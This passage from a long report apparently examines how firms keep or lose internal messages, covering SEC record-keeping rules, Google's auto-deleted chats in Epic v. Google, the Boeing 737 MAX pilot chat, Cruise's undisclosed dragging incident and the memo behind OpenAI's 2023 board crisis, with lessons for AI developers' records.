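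The SEC may now settle that question itself. Its regulatory agenda of 7 July 2026 listed two record-keeping proposals for October, one to clarify "business as such" for broker-dealers and one to amend the advisers' rule. Sidley notes that the agency labelled both "deregulatory" and expects them to narrow what firms must keep. The broker-dealer proposal might remove "business as such" from the rule, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

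As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have issued either proposal, so their wording is unknown. It has issued others from the same October list. On 2 October, Shaw's *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (2026) reported a proposal on advisers' custody of client assets. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reported a November proposal on executive pay. The delay may mean little, since Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026) cautions that most practitioners do not take the agenda's dates seriously. A proposal would also have to go through public comment and a final vote before it changed anyone's duties.

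Enforcement has changed faster than the rules. In March 2026 Uyeda said that the SEC would no longer prioritize cases that are only about off-channel messages, according to Nicodemus (2026) in *Compliance Week*. But the agency has kept its record-keeping charge against Arete, in a case where it also alleges fraud. FINRA, the industry's own regulator, fined the brokerage Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000 over off-channel messages in January 2026. In August, Sullivan (2026) told firms in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* not to expect the same shift from FINRA.

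### Strict liability or a safe harbour

Strict liability means a firm's efforts are no defence, so a regulator only needs to find a business text that the firm did not save. Under SIFMA's safe harbour, the two sides would instead dispute the quality of the firm's training, monitoring and discipline, and the firm would hold nearly all the evidence on that.

If a safe harbour had existed, each firm in the CFTC's 2022 cases could have argued that its ban on unapproved apps was well designed and that its staff had disobeyed it. That argument ought to fail where supervisors were texting too, since a policy that managers ignore is hardly "maintained", but the regulator would have to prove this separately for each firm.

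However, strict liability did not produce good records by itself. JPMorgan's duty to keep business messages was as strong when its staff were texting freely as when regulators fined it, but a large fine had become more likely. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the sweep made firms work harder at compliance, and even Atkins has acknowledged the industry's significant efforts, according to Katten's *SEC Chairman Atkins Outlines Vision and Priorities at SIFMA Compliance and Legal*. This is only moderate evidence that firms now save a larger share of their messages, because that share is harder to observe than effort.

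SIFMA also complains that the SEC gave firms no credit for good-faith efforts. That is wrong about penalties, since the SEC gave discounts for self-reporting, but it is fairer about liability. A finding of liability can harm a firm even without a fine. A broker-dealer that the SEC orders to carry out undertakings is automatically disqualified from FINRA membership and has to apply to stay in the industry.

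Strict liability looks helpful but probably not essential. A safe harbour could work if a firm had to earn it, for example by regularly checking whether a sample of staff, including executives, were using unapproved apps, and reporting the results. Such checks would bring back the privacy problem that Peirce and Uyeda raised. A safe harbour for any firm with a sensible policy and annual training would have excused much of the conduct in the sweep. The Qatalyst outcome suggests keeping the duty strict but allowing real effort to reduce the penalty to zero.

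### What a narrower rule would keep of internal warnings

A rule that covered only messages with clients would require a firm to keep almost none of its internal debate about risk. SIFMA's draft would require it to keep some, depending on who wrote the message, how many people received it and which software they used. The table applies the current rule and the draft to a few invented internal messages at a broker-dealer. Several of the answers are judgements about wording that no court has interpreted.

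| Message | Current Rule 17a-4(b)(4) | SIFMA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A broker texts a client to recommend a bond | Keep | Keep |
| A trader warns a group of registered colleagues that the bond is riskier than clients have heard | Keep | Keep |
| The trader sends the same warning to one registered colleague | Keep | Possibly not |
| An unregistered analyst tells another that the firm's risk model is understating losses on the bond | Probably keep | No duty |
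| The analyst writes this as a comment in a shared document | Unsettled | No duty |
| A supervisor answers "OK to keep selling?" with a thumbs-up | Unsettled | No duty |

The last three rows matter most for AI developers. Much of the reasoning behind a deployment decision is likely to be in comments on draft risk reports, tickets for unfinished safety work, and quick replies that serve as approvals. SIFMA's exclusions may be reasonable for a rule meant to protect brokerage customers, who never see such material. If the same exclusions applied to an AI developer, the company would have to keep an email assuring a customer that a model was safe, but could delete the comment in which an engineer disagreed.

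The limit to registered people would not carry over to AI developers, whose staff have no equivalent registration. A law could instead cover listed roles, such as running evaluations, reviewing risk reports or approving releases, but it would then miss a warning from an engineer on another team.

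## Google's auto-deleted chats in Epic v. Google

Google was not subject to a rule like the broker-dealers'. Like most companies, it could let office messages expire until it had reason to expect a lawsuit, and then it had to stop. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020. For about two and a half years afterwards, Google's chat system kept deleting messages between employees under a litigation hold.

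The lawsuit was about Google's control over how people get and pay for apps on Android phones. Epic had added hidden code to *Fortnite* so that players could pay without Google taking its 30% commission. Google removed the game from its Play Store, and Epic filed an antitrust suit the same day. Consumers, other developers and state attorneys general brought similar claims, and all the cases went before James Donato, a federal judge in San Francisco.

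### How the deletion worked

Google's employees used Google Chat, the company's own messaging tool. In most of their conversations, the "history" setting was off by default. When it was off, Chat deleted each message after 24 hours.

When Google put several hundred employees under a litigation hold for the Play Store cases, it automatically saved their emails but not their chats. The hold notice told them to avoid discussing the subjects of the case in Chat and, if they did, to turn history on for that conversation.

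Turning chat history on preserved only later messages. Suppose two managers start chatting about lunch at 10:00 on a Monday, and by 10:10 they are discussing what to pay a phone maker for favouring the Play Store. At 10:20 one of them remembers the hold and turns history on. The system keeps whatever they write from then on, but on Tuesday morning it deletes the earlier messages about the payment. To save those messages, one of the managers would have to copy them elsewhere before they expired.

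To preserve a relevant chat, even a conscientious employee therefore had to recognise that it was relevant before it began, which people cannot do reliably. The default setting also allowed employees who preferred to leave no record to do so without taking any action.

Google's short retention of chats long predated Epic's suit. Edelman's *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* describes a 2008 memo in which Kent Walker, then Google's general counsel, warned staff against writing down frank ideas that opponents could use in court and announced that Google would keep certain chats for less time. The US government later called the memo "an early hallmark of Google's intent to deprive litigants of evidence". Edelman, a longstanding critic of Google, reads it as all but telling employees to move sensitive discussions into chats that nobody would save. A company can also have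 ordinary reasons for such advice, since careless phrasing looks bad in court even when the conduct was lawful.

### Donato's findings of March 2023

In October 2020, Google told the court that it had taken appropriate steps to preserve relevant evidence, but did not mention that its chats were still being deleted automatically. The plaintiffs noticed how few chats Google had handed over and asked why. Google explained the practice about a year after its assurance to the court.

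Donato held an evidentiary hearing over two days in January 2023 and heard testimony from Google employees. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* reproduces parts of the transcript. On the first day, Donato said there was "little doubt" that chats could have contained relevant evidence. He also said that Google had let each person who received a hold notice decide whether to preserve chats.

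He issued his written findings on 28 March. Google had first claimed that it could not change the history setting for individual custodians, but the evidence at the hearing showed that it could and had chosen not to. Google had also never checked whether employees were following the instruction to switch history on, and some had ignored it.

After the hearing, Google produced about 52,000 chats that had survived. In some of them, employees asked to turn history off or to take a sensitive subject elsewhere. These messages are good evidence that staff understood how the setting worked and that some used it to avoid leaving a record. They don't reliably show how often this happened, because a conversation held entirely with history off would have left nothing to produce. The plaintiffs also received the chats late, after they had done much of their work on the case.

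Donato also considered Google's training. A course called "Communicate with Care" reminded employees that what they wrote could come out in lawsuits. In the later advertising case, the Justice Department made the more serious accusation that the course had taught staff to make emails look like confidential requests for legal advice, according to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*.

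Google mainly argued that it had taken reasonable steps, since the rule on lost electronic evidence "does not call for perfection", and that the plaintiffs had lost nothing important, because they already had a huge collection of contracts, emails, presentations and strategy papers. The second argument has some force, since formal documents can prove a lot about a business deal. However, a contract with a phone maker records what Google agreed to pay but may not show whether the managers who negotiated it wanted to keep a rival app store off the phone.

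Donato concluded from Google's conduct as a whole that the company had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. Google was an experienced litigant, and its employees used Chat for substantive business. It knew the messages were expiring and had the means to save them, but it did not save them or tell the court or the plaintiffs that they were being lost.

Google gave the court an assurance that left out the chats and made an inaccurate claim about the settings. Both are hard to reconcile with the more charitable reading that its lawyers thought of chat as casual conversation and never revisited an old default, though that reading might explain the first few weeks after Epic sued.

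### How Rule 37(e) applied to the chats

Donato decided the matter under Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence. The same rule governs a spoliation motion against the AI developer xAI. The table shows, in order, how the rule's questions apply to Google.

| Question | Answer in Google's case | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Did Google have a duty to preserve the chats? | Yes, from August 2020 at the latest | Without a duty, the rule allows no remedy |
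| Did it take reasonable steps? | No, it relied on each employee and did not check | If it had, the rule would allow no remedy despite the loss |
| Could the plaintiffs get the same information elsewhere? | No, the system had deleted the messages | If they could, the remedy would be to obtain it |
| Did the loss harm their case? | Google denied it | Harm allows measures no greater than necessary to cure it |
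| Did Google intend to deprive them of the evidence? | Yes | The court may allow or require an adverse inference, or decide the case against Google |

The last two questions are alternatives. If a court finds harm without intent, it can still order a milder remedy, such as letting the parties tell the jury about the loss. *Rule 37(e) the new law of electronic spoliation* explains that a court that finds intent can impose the severe measures without a separate finding of harm. The drafting committee reasoned that when someone deliberately destroys evidence, it is fair to suppose that the evidence was unfavourable and that its loss hurt the other side.

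The rule took this form in December 2015. Before then, several federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had accepted that negligence could justify an adverse inference. The revised rule requires what Allman (2024) calls "specific intent", a standard more favorable to companies than the old law.

The revised rule is harsher in another respect. The earlier text, which the e-Discovery Team prints alongside the revision, generally protected a party that lost data through the "routine, good faith operation" of its systems. Google's timer was certainly routine, but the drafters deleted that protection in 2015. A company in Google's position now has to show that it took reasonable steps to stop the automatic deletion.

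Intent is usually the hardest element to prove because people seldom write down that they are destroying evidence, so courts have to infer it from what people did. Sidley summarises *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the most severe sanction available, dismissal of a worker's employment discrimination suit. The trial judge had found that she deliberately deleted text messages and coordinated with other witnesses to do the same. The defendants had noticed that she seemed to abruptly stop writing to people she had been messaging almost every day.

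A gap like that stands out only when the messages around it were kept, which is rare in a system that deletes nearly everything after a day. Donato instead based his finding on how Google had set up and supervised its system. That makes it the more useful precedent for an organisation whose messages are deleted by default, although another judge could find only gross negligence on similar facts.

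### The sanctions and the verdict

In March 2023 Donato ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs for pursuing the chats. He put off any further sanction until both sides had finished gathering evidence, when the plaintiffs could better say what they were missing. He also refused to decide the case on the basis of the lost chats.

Every plaintiff except Epic had settled before the November trial, which revealed more about how Google handled sensitive discussions. Donato later wrote, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Google’s Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024), that employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed attorney-client privilege to keep communications secret. He also described "a widespread understanding" inside Google that people should discuss sensitive topics in ways that avoided preservation.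 Saving every chat would not have solved the privilege problem, because a company can still withhold a saved message by labelling it legal advice.

Donato called this the most serious and disturbing evidence of its kind that he had seen in his decade as a judge, according to the *Amicus Brief* that the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, filed when Google appealed. He said that the record would amply have justified stronger sanctions. Even so, he chose a permissive adverse inference instruction, which told jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes Donato calling this "a reasonable and proportionate remedy".

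Courts can go further. In the advertising case, the Justice Department asked the judge to presume that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google, as the filings in Edelman show. It also proposed barring witnesses who took part in the deletion from testifying in Google's favour about its intentions or the effects of its conduct on competition. Finally, it proposed stopping Google from citing a lack of direct evidence from the time. This last remedy fits the wrong closely because it would keep a party from benefiting from a gap in the evidence that it created.

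On 11 December 2023 the jury unanimously found for Epic on its antitrust claims, concluding that Google had illegally maintained monopolies over Android app distribution and in-app billing, among other violations.

Nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed to the verdict. The jury heard 45 witnesses over 15 days and had more than 300 documents in evidence. Its verdict covered markets, agreements and harm to Epic, but did not separate out the effect of the missing chats. Some of its conclusions, such as the boundaries of the market for Android apps, probably depended much more on the economists than on anything employees might have written in those chats.

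Comparing the case with Epic's similar suit against Apple, in which Apple won on most of the claims, reveals very little about the effect of Google's deleted chats. A judge decided the Apple case without a jury, and Epic argued for different markets and offered different evidence.

On 31 July 2025, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld both the verdict and the resulting injunction in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, in an opinion by McKeown (2025). The court staff's summary lists the issues the panel decided: whether Apple's victory limited Epic's arguments, whether a jury should have heard the case, how Donato had instructed the jury on antitrust law, and whether the injunction had enough support. The chats are not among these issues. According to the American Economic Liberties Project, Google had dismissed the chats in a footnote to its opening brief as irrelevant to its legal arguments.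 Donato's finding of intent still stands, but Google's defeat on appeal does not show that the Ninth Circuit endorsed it.

### The same chats before Mehta and Brinkema

Two other federal judges sharply criticised the same practice in cases the US government had brought against Google, but neither imposed a sanction.

Judge Amit Mehta heard the case about Google's dominance in internet search in Washington. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* records that the Justice Department told him Google had intentionally destroyed chats and repeatedly misled the government about it. In August 2024, Mehta ruled that Google had broken antitrust law. He wrote that its failure to preserve chats might warrant sanctions, but that sanctions would not change his assessment of its liability. He also warned that a company that leaves it to employees to identify and save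 evidence does so at its own risk, and that Google might not be so lucky next time.

Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, heard the case about Google's technology for placing ads on websites. In April 2025 she too found Google liable, and wrote that its disregard of the rules on preserving evidence "may well be sanctionable". She saw no need to draw an adverse inference because she had reached her decision on the evidence that survived.

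Mehta and Brinkema treated the missing messages differently from Donato partly because they sat without juries. In Epic's case, Donato had to tell a jury what it could infer from the missing messages. Mehta and Brinkema could weigh the gap themselves, or ignore it once they had enough other proof. Their restraint was efficient, but it means only Donato made a formal finding of intent.

Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports that plaintiffs in other cases have argued that Brinkema and Mehta withheld an adverse inference only because it was unnecessary. That is a fair account of Brinkema's decision, but it fits Mehta's less well, because he ruled for Google on some points, including whether it had monopoly power over search advertising as a whole, and still did not think sanctions would change the result.

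This approach does not fully deter companies from deleting messages. A judge may see no need to punish the loss of some documents if the surviving ones are damning. When the surviving documents contain little evidence, the lost messages could have decided the case, but the other side will struggle to show what was in them. Google lost all three cases, and in two of them the deletions added nothing to the judgment against it.

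The deleted chats have continued to cause Google trouble in other cases. In another advertising case, a group of states led by Texas asked the court in July 2024 to make Google answer questions about the deletions, which they alleged were "Google's policy and design". Private plaintiffs raised the same practice in a separate advertising case in New York. Disputes over preservation can take years and add legal fees, even when no judge imposes a penalty.

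### What changed afterwards

In February 2023, as Donato's decision approached and the Justice Department threatened to file its own motion, Google agreed to automatically save the chats of employees under a legal hold. It later made saving chats the default and stopped employees under a hold from turning history off.

Google could have taken this step in August 2020. It required no new software and no better judgement from employees. But it did not recover messages that had already expired, and it covered only Google's own system.

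The two US antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, also responded. On 26 January 2024 they announced new wording for the documents they send to companies (Covington, *Antitrust agencies clarify their position on companies preservation obligations*, 2024). The wording expressly covers collaboration tools and ephemeral messaging. It appears in letters telling companies to preserve evidence, in grand jury subpoenas, and in "second requests", the agencies' detailed demands for information when they examine a merger.

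The Justice Department named Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal as examples of the tools it meant. Manish Kumar, a department official, said that companies and their lawyers would no longer be able to "feign ignorance" about business conducted through disappearing messages. He warned that failing to produce those messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges.

The agencies said that these duties were longstanding and that their requests had long covered such messages. The new wording mainly makes it harder for a company to excuse losing them. If a letter names Signal, the company can hardly argue later that it didn't know the request covered it, and a court would more easily infer intent if the company left its deletion timers on. The Justice Department has since archived its announcement with a warning that the content may be outdated, so a company should follow the wording of the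 letter it receives. The new wording doesn't add to a company's duties before an agency contacts it.

### Google's freedom before the lawsuits

Donato accepted this limit in his March 2023 findings. He wrote that before the lawsuits, Google was free to set up an internal chat service with any retention period it chose. Once Google had reason to expect Epic's suit, leaving the same auto-delete timer running became a violation.

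The government's use of the 2008 memo weighs slightly against this. If a company shortens retention because it expects unspecified future lawsuits, a court may later treat that reason as evidence of intent once the company has a duty to preserve messages for a particular lawsuit. But a motive from 2008 cannot create that duty for a lawsuit nobody yet foresaw.

A company as large as Google has less of this freedom than Donato's remark suggests, because it is nearly always facing some investigation or lawsuit. The same is probably true of the biggest AI developers. But each legal hold covers only its own subject. If authors sue a developer for training a model on their books, the developer must keep messages about where it got the books. That hold would not require it to keep a chat in which two researchers doubt the results of a test of whether the same model could help someone make biological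 weapons.

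## What saved messages revealed at Boeing and Cruise

The aircraft maker Boeing and Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), still had many of their messages when investigators came, so it is possible to see what the messages added to certification papers, accident reports and vehicle data. Google's deleted chats can't be compared with its formal documents in this way.

The Boeing and Cruise cases illustrate what sort of fact can end up only in a chat and how easily a reader can misread a chat. Two chosen cases cannot show how often messages matter. Both are well known partly because the messages were embarrassing, and chats that only repeated the official file would have attracted little attention.

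### The Boeing pilots' chat

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* attributes the crashes mainly to the poor design of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that a single faulty sensor could trigger. Late in the plane's development, Boeing's engineers had extended MCAS to act at low speeds as well as high ones.

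Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, flew simulators rather than aircraft and made recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on pilot training and manuals. He asked the agency to leave MCAS out of both, saying it would operate only in rare circumstances. The FAA agreed, according to CKPG Today's *Messages from former Boeing test pilot reveal Max concerns*, and most pilots did not know the system existed until after the first crash.

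On the evening of 16 November 2016, Forkner exchanged instant messages with another technical pilot, Patrik Gustavsson, about a simulator session. He wrote that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2, which *Explosive text messages reveal Boeing knew of MCAS aggression in 2016* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) explains is a low speed. He added that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The FAA certified the plane less than four months later, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site.

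The chat showed that senior pilots had been worried about a critical part of the MAX's design and about whether regulators had been misled, according to Claims Journal (2019). This did not directly contradict Boeing's repeated statements that it had followed proper procedures to certify the plane. The certification file contained Forkner's assurances to the FAA, but not his later doubts about them.

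Fortune (2019) reports that Boeing had known about the messages since early 2019 and gave them to the Justice Department that February, the month before the second crash. It withheld them from the FAA because prosecutors were investigating how the plane was certified. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the FAA learned of them only on 17 October and said it was disappointed that Boeing had not disclosed them as soon as it found them.

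In PBS's *Pilot messages reveal 2016 concerns over safety of Boeing 737 Max*, the journalist David Shepardson asked whether the criminal investigation was a legitimate reason for Boeing's delay in giving the FAA the messages. A company's lawyers might well hesitate to give evidence to an agency whose own conduct could be under investigation. But the FAA was also reviewing a revised MCAS and deciding whether the plane could fly again. It needed a right to see the messages. A retention rule would not have solved this problem, because Boeing already had them.

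### Forkner's acquittal

In October 2021, federal prosecutors charged Forkner with six counts of fraud. The court dismissed two of them before trial, as FlightGlobal reports, and on 23 March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth took less than two hours to acquit him of the other four.

Prosecutors said he had learned that MCAS now worked at low speed and had deliberately hidden this from the FAA and airlines. The word "unknowingly" in his message suggests his earlier statements had been honest, so the case depended on what he knew and did afterwards.

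The defence said the message was about a faulty simulator. Its only witness, Boeing test pilot and engineer Barry St. Germain, testified that Forkner had filed a malfunction report about the incident. St. Germain had reproduced the fault and had it fixed. He also said that MCAS could not have activated in the flight condition Forkner was simulating. The routine malfunction report therefore gave the jury a plausible innocent explanation for a message that had looked like a confession.

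David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified for the prosecution that Forkner had phoned him some time after the session to ask whether MCAS now covered low speeds, and that he told Forkner it did. Forkner's lawyers replied that no email, text or memo mentioned such a call. They also showed that Boeing's engineers kept sending Forkner's group a document that still described the old version of MCAS. Their own slides, Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), add that the FAA knew about the change.

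Forkner's message was right about the plane, since engineers had extended MCAS to low speeds. But he could have written it because of a simulator fault, without knowing about their decision. The chat alone does not show whether he knew. The acquittal does not prove the defence's reading, because the jury only had to find reasonable doubt. Still, anyone who quotes the message as proof of a knowing lie is leaving out the evidence that raised that doubt.

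The tone of the messages probably made them look worse. Schaper reported for NPR that the two men were working late and bantering. In other messages, Forkner called regulators and colleagues idiots and clowns. The insults reflect badly on him but are weak evidence of what he knew about the software.

Boeing's account changed too. When the chat became public, the company attributed it to a simulator glitch. East Coast Radio's *Former Boeing pilot acquitted in trial over 737 MAX* reports that in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle over the crashes and said that two employees had misled the FAA. Companies settle for many reasons, so Boeing's statement is weak evidence against Forkner.

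Investigators could have reached several of the main conclusions about the MAX without the chat:

- MCAS could act at low speed and depended on a single sensor. The software and the engineers who designed it could establish this.
- Pilots were unaware of MCAS because the FAA had let Boeing leave it out of the manuals. The manuals and Forkner's requests to the agency show this.
- The FAA certified the plane without fully understanding MCAS. An international panel's report was out by 11 October 2019, as BloombergQuint's *Boeing Pilot Expressed Worries About 737 Max Safety in 2016* indicates, several days before the FAA heard about the messages.

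Two narrower conclusions rest on the chat:

- By 16 November 2016, Forkner had reason to ask whether MCAS still worked as he had told the FAA.
- He and Gustavsson felt that others at Boeing were not giving them the data they needed.

The chat and the formal file could not settle whether Forkner knew about the design change, and apparently nobody wrote down the phone call that was the best evidence.

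### What Cruise's staff knew, hour by hour

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its regulators, on 25 January 2024. The firm had reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It had not interviewed any regulators or finished its document review. Stanford CIS (2024) also criticises the report for not covering GM's internal discussions, although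 GM had pressed Cruise to disclose the dragging in a later filing.

The table lists the events of that night and the next day. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. The DMV is California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issued Cruise's driverless permit.

| Time | What staff knew | What Cruise told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| From 10:17 p.m. | A contractor at the scene photographs a trail of blood and has some understanding of the dragging | Police receive a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
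| 12:53 a.m. | Press staff do not yet know, by their later account | A press release blames the Nissan and does not mention the dragging |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, an engineering director, posts on Slack that the car drove on for one or two car lengths | – |
| 6:00 to 6:45 a.m. | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting that discusses the movement, and senior leaders then discuss it separately | Press staff go on telling reporters that the car stopped immediately |
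| 8:28 a.m. | – | An executive emails the DMV's director a summary without the dragging |
| 9:05 a.m. | Staff prepare an answer for NHTSA on why the car moved again | – |
| 10:05 a.m. | – | The mayor's office sees the full video over a bad connection, and Cruise does not mention the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | – | NHTSA sees only part of the video, and Cruise does not mention the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | – | The DMV sees a video, and Cruise does not mention the dragging |
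| 12:05 to 12:40 p.m. | Engineers show the crisis team and senior leaders a chart of the car's movements | A call to the CPUC leaves out the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | – | NHTSA receives the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | – | Cruise's first written report to NHTSA leaves out the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | – | City transport, police and fire officials see the full video clearly and ask about the dragging, which Cruise confirms |

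(Quinn Emanuel also gives 9:05 for the meeting with the mayor's office, but Wood attended that meeting and was preparing for NHTSA at the time, so 10:05 is more likely.)

Wood posted his Slack message almost seven hours before the NHTSA meeting, in a channel with 77 employees, and he led the presentation to NHTSA himself. The message makes it very hard to believe that Cruise's staff briefed NHTSA and the DMV before anyone properly understood what had happened. Cruise could have argued this if nothing but the formal documents had survived, because the engineers' full analysis reached the crisis team just after the DMV meeting.

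Notes from the 9:05 meeting record Alicia Fenrick, a senior Cruise lawyer, calling the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Shortly after the DMV meeting, she wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in" that the car had moved. The filed copy of the report shows many such messages as images, and Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, typed them out. The answers for NHTSA were in a shared Google document, the kind of text that SIFMA's proposed wording would exempt from brokers' retention rules.

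Messages are weaker evidence of what any one person knew. David Estrada, the executive who wrote to the DMV's director, belonged to the channel where Wood had posted, but that does not prove he had read the post. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president, was on the attendance list for the 6:00 meeting, but she said she first noticed the movement while showing the video to the mayor's office. Similarly, a warning in a busy channel would not prove that the person approving a deployment had seen it.

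### Messages that are easy to misread

At 1:12 a.m., Raman asked Wood for a clip that showed the woman landing in front of the Cruise car, and told him to "cut it there". There is no firm evidence that anyone in management knew about the dragging when she sent this, two and a half hours before Wood's post, although it looks like an order to hide the dragging when read beside regulators' later complaints. The clip would have left out Cruise's own collision with the woman, which suggests that some staff wanted flattering footage. The idea had come from Estrada, though, and Raman soon joined another colleague in arguing for the most complete video then available. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that regulators saw the shorter version. Before the NHTSA meeting, staff chose the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball".

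Some messages also present second-hand information as first-hand. In November, one employee texted that he had heard a colleague tell people they were lucky the DMV had missed the dragging. He later told investigators that he had not heard this directly.

A misunderstanding on Slack affected Cruise's ten-day report to NHTSA. The paralegal preparing the report asked whether there were any updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian. A colleague replied, "Unfortunately no." He meant that he had no news of the pedestrian's medical condition, but the paralegal thought he was answering both questions. The report therefore stated that there were no updates, although more than 100 people had joined a meeting about the dragging a week earlier.

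Even 205,000 documents did not establish how much of the video the DMV had seen. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting said Wood played all 45 seconds, though with connection problems. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Wood had played the full video, but a recording of the call would have been better evidence than messages about it.

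The closest thing to a deployment decision that day was also poorly documented. At the 12:40 meeting, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because they thought the data did not justify a shutdown. Vogt "reportedly" called the accident an extremely rare event. Quinn Emanuel quotes no message or minutes for this exchange, so readers cannot tell how strongly anyone argued for stopping the cars.

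The next table separates the conclusions that formal documents could support from those that needed something else.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The car dragged the woman about 20 feet | Formal: the car's data and video |
| Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left this out | Formal: the reports |
| Senior leaders had a full analysis by 12:40 p.m. | Formal: the engineers' chart and the meeting record |
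| An engineer knew by 3:45 a.m. | Messages alone |
| West told Vogt and five other leaders at 6:25 a.m. | Messages alone |
| Staff saw the movement as a major issue before meeting NHTSA | Working notes |
| A senior lawyer realised that regulators had missed it | Messages alone |
| What the DMV saw | Unsettled |
| Why the fleet kept running | Mostly people's memories |

### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, file regular reports and meet with the agency quarterly, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024). NHTSA could make most of its case from formal documents, because its rules required a description of what happened after a crash and two of Cruise's reports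 had left out the dragging. The Products Liability Law Reporter notes that Cruise maintained it had carried out a reasonable review in good faith.

The criminal case was different because it involved intent. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). Officials credited the company for its prompt internal investigation, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

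Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's staff meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a mistaken belief that regulators would understand what happened from the video alone. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the later admission, although a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and the admission does not identify which employees had the intent. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and relied heavily on what employees told it. Its report quotes many of the messages, so readers can judge whether it was too generous.

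## OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and the memo sent by disappearing email

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid" with it. More than 750 employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board gave the public almost no details. Much of what outsiders now know comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit challenging OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

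When the directors were deciding whether Altman should keep his job, one of the accusations against him concerned a deployment decision. He had allegedly misreported whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review before release. The independent directors received the accusation in a memo sent by disappearing email.

### The memo and its screenshots

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, wrote the memo. Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025. He testified that he had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. The memo he put together ran to 52 pages, and its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever told the lawyers he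 had thought the board should fire Altman.

Most of the screenshots, perhaps all, came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*).

Outside directors mostly see the papers that management prepares for them. The screenshots showed them what executives had been writing to each other, but Murati had chosen what to pass on. A screenshot also leaves out the messages before and after it.

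Sutskever had checked very little of this material. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him about a passage on why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran. Sutskever had heard the story from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he had not asked Lightcap about it. He also had not checked a claim about an earlier job held by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Checking it "didn't occur to me", he said. He said he had fully believed Murati and now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

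The memo is therefore good evidence of what information the independent directors had before they fired Altman, but much weaker evidence of what Altman had done.

### Fear of leaks and the copies that survived

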